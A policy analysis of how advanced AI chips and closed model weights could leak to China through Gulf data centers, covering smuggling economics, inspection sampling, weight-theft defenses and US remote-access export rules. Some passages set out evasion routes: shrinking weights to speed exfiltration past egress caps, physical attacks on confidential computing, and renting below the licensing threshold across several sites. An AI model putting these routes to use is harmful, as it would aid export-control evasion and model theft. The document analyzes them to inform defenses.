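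Customs records offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries can record the same goods differently for innocent reasons, but it is hard to explain a $3.2 billion gap by bookkeeping alone.

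When restricted B300 chips turned up in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be fair as a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, but if Epoch AI is even roughly right, smuggled chips are a significant share of the computing power available to Chinese developers.

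By this measure, a Gulf theft would have to be very large to matter much to China. All 35,000 chips that the US licensed for G42 in November 2025 would use about 70 megawatts, less than 5% of the SemiAnalysis figure. But even a few racks would be worth a lot of money to an individual thief.

### What a stolen rack would fetch

In November 2026, vendors in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for a server with eight B300 chips, up from $2 million two months earlier. The same server costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. These figures come from a Washington Post report cited in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026). A smuggler who bought at the US price would make $2.4 million to $2.9 million per server before expenses, or at least $300,000 per chip.

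Five GB300 racks hold 360 chips, which would sell for $135 million to $153 million at the Shenzhen price per chip, and a thief would have no purchase cost to recover. This estimate is generous because the chips depend on the rack's cooling and wiring, so they are harder to sell separately. Even a tenth of that price would leave plenty of money to bribe a warehouse manager.

The incentive to smuggle chips has probably grown since the US restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers are now offering thousands of B300s that data centers had planned to rent to Chinese customers. So these chips have become easier to find outside China, while buyers in China are paying more for them.

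### Are the racks too heavy to smuggle?

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser when Washington made the Gulf deals, argued that critics were wrong to imagine someone carrying these chips out in a briefcase, because they sit in racks that are taller than a person and weigh more than a ton. He said an inspector could check whether they were still there by walking in and counting them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that the racks were too big to smuggle.

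The size and weight of a server rack are poor safeguards against smuggling. A GB300 rack is about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but a forklift and a truck can move it. One has apparently reached Shanghai. The Business Times (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reports that a Chinese company offered the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), and that the lender's filings of November 2026 include its serial number. The reported filings do not establish how the rack got there, and a borrower might lie about its collateral. But if the filings are accurate, the rack's size did not prevent someone from moving it to Shanghai.

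A rack can also be taken apart, because technicians can slide out its 18 trays, each holding four chips, for repair. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used thousands of chips that smugglers dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

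Sacks had a stronger argument about counting. A few hundred racks in one hall, all running and all on an inventory, are much easier to track than boxes that pass through a series of traders. But a count alone is not enough. Inspectors at Company-1's warehouse also counted, and reportedly reached a total of 2,107. To make a count useful, inspectors have to read each chip's identity electronically while the machine is running, because anyone with a hair dryer can move a sticker from one machine to another.

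The argument also assumes that the host lets inspectors in. If the host government itself decided to keep the chips, it would not need to move them, so their weight would be no obstacle.

### Counting 486 racks

Suppose a company has installed 35,000 chips at 72 to a rack, or about 486 racks, and five of the racks are now missing. An inspector who checks all 486 against the inventory will notice.

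An inspector with less time might pick 50 racks from the inventory at random, leaving 436 unchecked. The chance that a particular missing rack is among the unchecked ones is 436 in 486. If it is, 435 unchecked places remain among the other 485, and so on for all five. The chance of overlooking every missing rack is therefore:

436/486 × 435/485 × 434/484 × 433/483 × 432/482 ≈ 0.58

So the inspector finds the theft about 42% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require a sample of 219 racks, nearly half the hall. Four checks a year of 50 racks each, with a new random sample each time, would find the theft about 89% of the time if it happened before the first check.

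A thief who took one tray from each of 90 racks would have 360 chips, as many as five full racks hold. An inspector who only counted racks would not notice, but one who electronically queried every chip in 50 random racks would almost certainly find at least one of the 90 with a missing tray.

These checks are simple, but they take staff time. At ten minutes per rack, one inspector would need 81 hours, or about two working weeks, to check all 486. The UAE's full allowance of 500,000 chips a year would fill nearly 7,000 racks, which would take the same inspector about 29 weeks. Spreading the chips over several sites would add travel time.

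BIS has few people to do these counts. It has had only about ten export control officers posted abroad in recent years, including one in the UAE. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, points out that BIS polices the chip trade with a fraction of the money that smugglers move through it. In November, according to Shalev, the Commerce Department reassigned export-control agents to the security detail of its secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS could do a full count at one Gulf site, but probably not regular full counts at all of them unless it hires more people or relies on outside auditors.

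### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification could do part of this work remotely. A server at a known location sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into its hardware. The server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip, and the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 6,500 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would need at least 65 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi.

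A chip's reply to a server can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, as long as nobody has copied the chip's key. A slow reply proves little, because a smuggler, a busy network or an indirect cable route could have delayed it. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

The method is too coarse to tell one building from another. It could show that a chip had not gone to Shanghai, but a 500-kilometer circle around Abu Dhabi includes all of Qatar and part of Iran. It also works only on chips that are switched on and connected. A chip that doesn't respond may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or still in its crate. A chip that a Chinese customer is using over the internet will pass the check, because it has not moved.

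In December 2025, Nvidia presented its own version of location verification, software that data center operators can choose to install. It can estimate a chip's location from the time the chip takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Because the software is optional, it might help an honest operator reassure the US government, but it would not stop smugglers, who would leave it out. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for exported advanced chips, but it does not appear to have become law.

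American policymakers increasingly see the method as a good way to detect smuggling, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the Gulf it would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. If 34,000 of 35,000 chips responded promptly from Abu Dhabi every day, an inspector could go to the storeroom and ask to see the other 1,000.

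## Stealing closed model weights served from the UAE

An inspector could count every chip in a data center without learning whether someone had copied the weights of a model running there. No such theft from a Gulf data center is publicly known, but closed model weights are already in the region. Microsoft and OpenAI run closed models on chips in the UAE for customers who want their data processed inside the country.

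### Which closed models run there

Microsoft (2025) reported in November that it had chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, and licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. It was using the chips to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. Access does not prove that a model runs in the UAE, since a customer in Dubai can send requests to a server in Sweden.

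Microsoft's terms of sale are a better guide to where a model runs. Microsoft may process a request to a "global" deployment in any of its regions that has the model, but it processes a request to a "regional" deployment in the region the customer chose. In June 2026 it offered six OpenAI models on regional terms in UAE North, one of its cloud regions. An anonymous respondent to a customer's question on Microsoft's support site wrote that Microsoft designed this service to run the model itself inside the UAE North data center (Ramakrishnan 2025).

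OpenAI launched its own version in August 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. OpenAI promises approved business and university customers that only AI chips inside the UAE will run the model on their prompts and files. Other steps, such as extracting the text from an uploaded PDF, may still happen abroad. At first this covered only GPT-5.2. By late October, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* also listed two newer models, and in November OpenAI offered all three to software developers.

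| Service | Closed models that run in the UAE | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, reserved capacity in UAE North (June 2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, o1, o3-mini | Up to GPT-5.5, on global terms only |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for businesses and universities (October 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Not offered with UAE processing |
| OpenAI, access for developers (November 2026) | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra offered with regional processing in the US and Europe only |

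Neither company lists a comparable service in Saudi Arabia.

Microsoft owns the chips it uses in the UAE, and some are in buildings that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna built for it. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, written after a research visit in late 2024, describes three such data centers under construction, with capacities of 30, 30 and 100 megawatts.

OpenAI has not said whose chips it uses. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* linked the August launch to Stargate UAE, which it described as starting to come online in phases. But in late October G42 still had no date for the first 200 megawatts, so OpenAI is more likely using an existing data center.

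Neither company has disclosed where in the UAE it stores the weights or who holds the keys that decrypt them. Microsoft says its 2025 export licenses include "stringent technology safeguards" and that it has a binding agreement with G42 on cybersecurity, physical security and technology transfer. OpenAI lets some customers encrypt their content with keys they manage, but this protects their prompts and files, not the model weights. Companies may withhold security details to keep them from thieves, so the lack of disclosure is not evidence of weak protection, but outsiders have to judge the risk from how the technology works.

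### Why a local answer needs a local copy

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a fragment of text, about four letters long in English. For each token, the chips have to read all or a large share of the model's weights, so the weights need to be in the chips' own memory.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1 terabyte. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs at least four, and a rack of 72 could hold 18 copies. A busy site would have many copies in memory and at least one on disk, from which machines reload the weights after a restart.

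The operator can't avoid this by keeping the weights in America and sending them over as needed. A connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes to send 1 terabyte. If the chips had to fetch the weights for every token, or fragment of a word, a customer would wait about 13 minutes for each one.

OpenAI has promised to run GPT-5.5 on chips in the UAE, which requires having a usable copy of the model's weights in the country.

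### Abroad, a few months late, or on site

A company that wants Emirati customers can choose how much to expose.

| | Serve from abroad | Serve older models locally | Serve the newest models locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief could copy in the UAE | No weights | A model that better ones have overtaken | The company's best model |
| What the customer gets | The best model, but prompts leave the country | Local processing with a weaker model | Local processing with the best model |
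| What the Gulf chips are for | Other work | Everyday requests | Any request |

Serving customers from abroad is the safest choice for the weights, and OpenAI often does this. It stores data locally for customers in Britain, Japan, Canada and four other regions without promising to run the model there. It makes that promise only in the United States, Europe and the UAE.

Speed is a weak argument for going further. Frankfurt is about 4,800 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a signal in optical fiber takes at least 48 milliseconds to make the round trip. Real cables follow longer routes, but even 150 milliseconds is short compared with the several seconds a chatbot takes to write an answer. The delay would matter more for a live voice conversation.

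Emirati law is a stronger reason to serve models from inside the country. Companies must store and process health data there unless the government grants an exception. CSIS gives the example of M42, G42's healthcare company, which had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project. M42 would need an exception to send data from those samples to a model in Frankfurt. The government could grant one or change the law, but it wants the data kept in the country, partly to keep it from foreign governments.

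American companies have their own reason to run models in the Gulf. They are short of electricity at home, and the Gulf offers a great deal of it. A gigawatt campus is worth much less to them if it isn't allowed to host good models.

OpenAI's current practice is closest to serving older models. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and was available for local processing in the UAE in August 2026, eight months later. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the gap was at most six months. OpenAI has not given security as the reason, and the delay might come from a shortage of suitable chips or the work of setting up the service.

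The Emirati side might accept a deliberate delay. A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that the United States could, for example, keep each new generation of chips to itself for six months before exporting it. The same approach would work for models and be easier to carry out, because a company only has to wait before copying a file.

An older model is still worth stealing because whoever has the weights can run it without the developer watching and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The files also reveal the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers. Most of this value disappears once anyone can download an equally good model for free, so how long a developer should wait before serving a model from the UAE depends on how quickly published models catch up.

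### Hackers, insiders and the host state

The host country hardly matters to a hacker working over the internet. In June 2026 Microsoft also offered GPT-4.1 on regional terms in Brazil, Switzerland, South Korea and India, among other places. A hacker in Beijing can try all of them and needs only one to be badly defended. The developer's own network in its home country, which holds unreleased models, may be a better target than any of them. A site in the UAE adds one more copy to attack, and a dispersed Emirati network would add several, but closing the UAE site would still leave the hacker many other copies to try.

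Location matters more when the thief is an insider. An administrator can copy files, and a technician can remove a drive. Data centers in Texas have the same jobs, but in the UAE the local security services can pressure the people in them, many of whom are foreigners who need a permit to live in the country. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, from 40 nationalities, and nearly 100 of the employees are engineers. It has not said how many of them, if any, can access machines that hold weights.

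A US company that operates the site can keep the most powerful accounts in America and let local staff handle only hardware. If the host operates the site, a government that wanted the weights might only have to ask the host's administrators for them.

A host state has advantages that no other thief has. It can send people into the building at night, tap the cables, or keep a server and study it for months. It doesn't need to hide the theft from local police. The UAE also has experience in covert hacking. CSIS cites a *Wired* article about years of operations against journalists and activists by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a state-controlled company. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. This is evidence that the UAE can hack covertly and is willing to do so against critics, but it doesn't show that the UAE has tried to steal an American company's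 models.

At present the Emirati government has little reason to steal the weights. It can buy access to the same models, and it could lose access to future chips if a theft were discovered. It would have more reason if it expected to lose access to the models, as customers lost access to two of Anthropic's in June 2026. If its hospitals and ministries depended on such a model, it would have a motive to secure a copy before the next American order cut off access.

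### Limiting what can leave over the network

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out. At 10 gigabits per second, sending 1 terabyte takes about 13 minutes, which is short enough to finish before anyone reacts. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the data center in a given time, is meant to slow this down. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, the same transfer would take 1,000 days, and the model would be nearly three years old by the end.

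Limiting outgoing traffic helps protect a model's weights because they are much larger than the answers it sends to users. A data center that only serves a model also has no ordinary reason to send the weights anywhere, since new copies come from the developer. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

But a site that produces a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes of answers a second, or about 345 gigabytes a day. A cap of 1 gigabyte a day would cut off nearly all its customers.

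| Outgoing traffic a thief can use | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| A full 10-gigabit connection | 13 minutes |
| 345 gigabytes a day, as much as all the answers of the busy site | 3 days |
| 3.45 gigabytes a day, or 1% of that | 290 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days |

A site can stay under 1 gigabyte a day if it produces fewer than about 2,900 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per customer, that allows about 58 answers at a time, which could be enough for a government department but not for a national chatbot.

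A busy site needs both a cap and monitoring. The operator can set the cap slightly above normal traffic and investigate any excess, so that a thief has to hide the weights among the answers and send them out slowly. The operator can also send all answers through one gateway, which is the only outside connection for the machines that hold the weights. The gateway passes only text and compares its volume with what customers have paid for.

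A thief can also shrink the file. Storing each parameter in half a byte makes the model somewhat worse but halves the time needed to steal it. At 1 gigabyte a day, the theft would still take 500 days.

Egress limits fail if the thief controls the equipment that enforces them. If G42's technicians run the routers, the limits restrain an outside hacker but not G42. The limits also have to cover every connection, including the separate network that administrators use for repairs. They don't stop someone from physically carrying the weights out, since 1 terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone.

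### Encrypting weights on someone else's premises

Ordinary encryption protects model weights on a stolen drive or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can use them, and an administrator could then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with hardware that keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that even the machine's own administrator can't read.

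The owner of the weights also needs a way to tell from far away that the hardware is genuine and runs the right software. This is called remote attestation. Designs differ in detail, but the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights in the United States and sends the file to Abu Dhabi. It keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. When a machine in Abu Dhabi starts up, its processors compute a fingerprint of the software they load. Changing even one line of that software would give a different fingerprint.
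3. The developer's key server sends the machine a random number. The machine returns the number with the fingerprint, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The random number prevents someone from replaying an old answer.
4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area of that machine can open.
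6. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering customers. When it shuts down, it loses the key and has to ask again.

How well encryption protects the weights depends on who holds the keys. If OpenAI held them in California, a drive stolen from Abu Dhabi would be unreadable, and OpenAI could refuse to release the key the next time a machine restarted. It could not immediately stop a machine that was already running, so a host that expected a refusal would keep the power on. If the host held the keys, encryption would still protect the weights from burglars but not from the host.

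The list of approved software deserves as much protection as the keys. Someone who can add to it could approve a program that loads the weights and writes them to an ordinary disk. A careful developer would require several people to sign off on each change, including some outside the host country.

Confidential computing is already used in the UAE, but to protect customers' data from the cloud provider and the US government rather than to protect a model's weights from the host. G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that software from Core42, G42's cloud company, encrypts Emirati data on Microsoft's cloud. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over the data, Microsoft could comply, but the recipient couldn't read it. One machine can in principle protect both data and weights, if the customer and the model's developer each release their keys only to software that both have checked.

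Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated confidential computing. This weakness matters most when the attacker is the host state, which has the machines on its territory for years and can afford a laboratory. Confidential computing is therefore a strong defense against a dishonest administrator or a thief with a stolen drive, but it only makes theft by the host government slower and more expensive. The developer also needs other protection, such as cameras it can watch from abroad and cases that erase the keys when someone opens them.

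### Security made for criminals

The best independent look inside a G42 site comes from the CSIS researchers, who toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. According to the companies, its protection against hackers, insiders and break-ins included more than 100 controls from the US government catalog NIST SP 800-53. The researchers found this plausible and in line with normal American commercial practice, but they could not fully verify it because the strength of such controls often depends on technical details. The Emirati government paid for some delegation members' travel and accommodation but did not fund or help write the report.

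CSIS also cites a September 2024 Semafor report that US defense contractors audit the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses China could exploit. An audit that includes attempts to break in would reveal more than a guided tour, but the contractors' results are not public.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, offers a scale for judging such controls, with five security levels defined by the attacker each should stop: amateurs, opportunistic professionals, crime syndicates and insiders, the routine operations of the most capable states, and those states' highest-priority operations. CSIS says standard data center security is aimed mainly at privacy problems and cybercrime, which would put it around level 2 or 3. In January 2025, CSIS summarized RAND's work as finding that weights need much better protection than AI companies or cloud providers were achieving,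 whether in the United States or the UAE. Companies may have improved since then. If they have not, moving the weights to Virginia would remove the Emirati state's physical access but leave them vulnerable to Chinese state hackers.

### An unenforced rule on weights

US export rules contain one control aimed directly at model weights, ECCN 4E091, which BIS added to its list of controlled goods and technology in January 2025. It covers unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If a GB300 performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach that number in about 58 days. OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it used to train GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't be certain whether the models it serves in the UAE are above the threshold.

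The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) would have let OpenAI take its models to the UAE. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could take controlled weights to most of the world, including the UAE, without a license. They had to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of the security guidelines BIS had written for approved foreign data centers, even if the facility itself was not approved. An Emirati company such as G42 would have needed a license to receive the weights.

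The rule also covered weights produced abroad with controlled American chips. A Gulf partner could not have removed such a model from the rule's scope by training it further or storing its parameters at lower precision.

The rule would have bound the companies that hold weights, but its licensing requirement would not have stopped thieves, who are already breaking the law. Its practical value was in the storage terms, which would have legally required American companies to guard their weights abroad.

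They have no such duty under the rule today. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, now marks the rule as defunct. That is true in practice for weights, but BIS still uses the rule's license requirement for chips.

The conditions attached to chip licenses once filled part of the gap. Microsoft's licenses included cybersecurity requirements, and securing the chips also gives some protection to the weights on them. But Microsoft is one of the approved users on Supplement No. 8, so its conditions have probably lapsed for the same reason as G42's. Microsoft's agreement with G42 is a private contract and does not depend on a license. Otherwise, companies now largely decide which weights to put in the UAE and how to guard them, though Washington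 can still intervene case by case, as it did with Anthropic.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A developer can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights, by sending it a very large number of questions and training another model to imitate the answers. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but making it requires only access to the service and chips for training.

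Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is no more of a risk in the Gulf than elsewhere. A developer in Shanghai can query a model hosted in Texas as easily as one hosted in Abu Dhabi, and encryption or guards at the data center make no difference. The relevant defenses are checking who opens an account, limiting how much each customer can ask, and monitoring for suspicious patterns.

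OpenAI customers who want processing in the UAE need approval for an arrangement that keeps most of their content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs, so OpenAI has less to search if it later suspects copying. It sets a similar condition for regional data storage everywhere else outside the United States.

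## Renting Gulf compute to Chinese developers

A Chinese company that wants to train its own AI model needs thousands of advanced chips for weeks or months, and it can rent them over a network. Until November 2026, US export rules mostly did not restrict such rentals. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced a rule that requires a license when a foreign data center, including one in the Gulf, supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

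There is no publicly documented case of a Chinese developer renting restricted chips at one of the new Gulf campuses. Journalists have documented such rentals in Southeast Asia, where they were generally legal.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls cover items such as chips and software. A seller may need permission to export an item, and its new owner may need permission to pass it on. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Abu Dhabi, the chip stays in its rack and keeps the same owner. The company sends in data and instructions and receives the results.

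BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center could therefore rent chips to customers in a country where it could not have shipped them.

Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary, rather than renting them, is restricted. Since November 2023, BIS has required a license for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, it was unclear whether this requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License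 Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS did not ask bona fide data center operators to stop their ongoing use of the chips.

Alibaba, for example, has cloud data centers in Dubai. It needed a license under the guidance to install a single GB300 there, but under the general regulations it could have rented 10,000 of them without a license, unless the supplier had reason to know that the work would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Individual export licenses could be stricter, and those for the Gulf reportedly limited remote access from China.

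The House of Representatives also tried to close this gap in mid-January 2026, when it passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

### What a customer can train in 60 days

The amount of computation in a training run is roughly:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

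The third term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data and for each other. A well-run job might achieve 40% of the peak.

Nvidia lists the peak speed of a 72-chip GB300 rack as 360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications and that developers seldom use in training. Without it the rack's peak is half as high, which comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so 10,000 chips give:

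10,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations

With 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training, the chip is twice as fast and the total is about 10²⁶.

The 60-day rental would provide about 16 times the estimated compute used to train V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3's training.

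Renting would also be cheaper than buying the hardware. The rental comes to 14.4 million chip-hours, or about $58 million at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. At the prices Shenzhen vendors were asking in November, 10,000 smuggled B300s would cost around $4 billion. The buyer could use them for years, but a company that wants one good model soon has an obvious reason to rent.

When training ends, the customer downloads the model's weights. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. A limit on outbound data strict enough to stop this would also stop honest customers from downloading models they had paid to train.

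The file itself is also no longer subject to a specific export control. The November rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the Biden-era control on closed weights, which BIS had never enforced, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Washington can now restrict the computing power used to produce a model more easily than the model itself.

### What the November rule requires

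The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence, as a recent executive order requires.

| | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| Who needs a license | Anyone exporting, reexporting or transferring the chips who knows they are for such a data center; later, the data center's owner or operator if it starts serving these customers |
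| Which chips | Advanced AI chips and the servers containing them, including US chips built into foreign-made equipment |
| Which customers | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo |
| How much computing power | More than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) |
| Which data centers | Those abroad, whoever owns them |
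| What is exempt | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |
| Existing rentals | The data center must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue |

The rule therefore applies even if the data center is foreign-owned or the Chinese customer signs the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai. It also covers indirect access, such as renting through a reseller.

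The main legal difficulty was that renting out a chip doesn't move it, so BIS controlled the chip's use. Under the export regulations, a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country can count as a transfer, even if the item stays where it is. An operator that bought chips for a local bank and later gives a Chinese developer access to them may need a license for that change, even if it had no part in the original export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but doesn't entirely overturn it.

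The threshold is low compared with the computing power used in a big training run. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, at whichever precision gives the highest result. A GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 60,000 and the threshold is 200 chips, or fewer than three racks. For the older H100, with a TPP of about 15,800, the threshold is around 760 chips.

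A developer could still do useful work below the threshold. With 200 GB300s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, it could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in about 190 days. It could also rent a couple of racks at each of several unrelated sites. This arrangement would suit experiments or answering users' requests better than training one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly.

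BIS anticipated part of this by counting linked data centers together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If G42 spreads its planned campus over several locations but runs them as one system, a Chinese customer could not get a separate allowance at each one.

Under the license requirement, BIS will review applications case by case, so it could approve a Chinese retailer's customer-service system and refuse a frontier training run. Since January 2026, it has also considered some direct sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for selling chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 there, including customer checks and limits on remote access. A Chinese developer that can get H200s at home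 would look to foreign data centers for newer chips.

The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad, so renting out a chip that never left Texas appears to fall outside it. Its exemption for companies headquartered in the United States applies only to the new licenses for shipping chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. So an American cloud company with a data center in Abu Dhabi still needs a license to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese developer.

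The rule could change. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable", and operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to contest them.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to process the applications and look for violations.

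### What this means for the UAE

Section 744.24 of the export regulations controls remote access, and Part 744 applies even to the UAE's approved users. On that reading, G42 can import 10,000 GB300s without a license but needs one before it rents more than about 200 of them to Chinese developers. The same applies to Microsoft and Oracle in the UAE.

Critics claimed in August 2026 that the UAE's new status had removed the limits on Chinese access to its chips. They were largely right about renting at the time. The main limits on renting had been conditions in G42's licenses, which had probably lapsed in July, and the general regulations did not treat ordinary renting as an export. The critics were wrong about purchases, because a Chinese company in Abu Dhabi still needed a license to receive chips.

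Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that license-free shipment still depended on the status of all the end users as well as the recipient. If a Chinese company renting a chip counted as an end user, G42 could not have imported the chip for it without a license. But by the logic of the 2009 opinion, the company was only buying a service.

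The claim has been out of date since 19 November, because large rentals to Chinese companies now need a license in the UAE, as they do in other foreign countries. But Washington has not regained everything it gave up in July. A license condition could forbid all Chinese remote access and require G42 to report its customers every quarter. The November rule permits rentals below the threshold, and violations above it may stay hidden unless someone checks. Humain, by contrast, is subject to both the new rule and the conditions of its own license.

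The rule has also made it somewhat unclear whether Emirati companies that are not on the approved list still need a license. In July, BIS relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement to keep them covered. The November rule rescinds that requirement, restores the older one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds the five countries with a high risk of diversion. The UAE is not one of the five, and it left D:4 in July.

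Unless another provision keeps the July arrangement in force, a private Emirati company could now argue that it needs no license for Nvidia's best chips. BIS probably did not intend this, since it would make the list of approved chip buyers almost pointless. An exporter would be wise to get a written answer from BIS before shipping.

BIS does have a strong threat to use against host governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The UAE only recently gained its higher status, and G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, seven weeks after the deadline for existing rentals.

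### Who has rented chips abroad

The best-documented cases come from Southeast Asia. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, where they planned to train a model and take it home. Carrying the data by hand was probably quicker than sending it over the internet, and it attracted less attention.

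In November 2025 the same newspaper reported a larger and more open arrangement. Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, an earlier version of the GB300, and was to rent them to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The deal was arguably legal because Indosat was not Chinese and INF Tech never took possession of the chips. By the calculation above, with a TPP of about 40,000 per chip, the deal was nearly eight times the new threshold, so Indosat would need a license for it today.

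The rental business grew large enough that one company, Megaspeed, had $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling. Arab News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) discusses the November rule.

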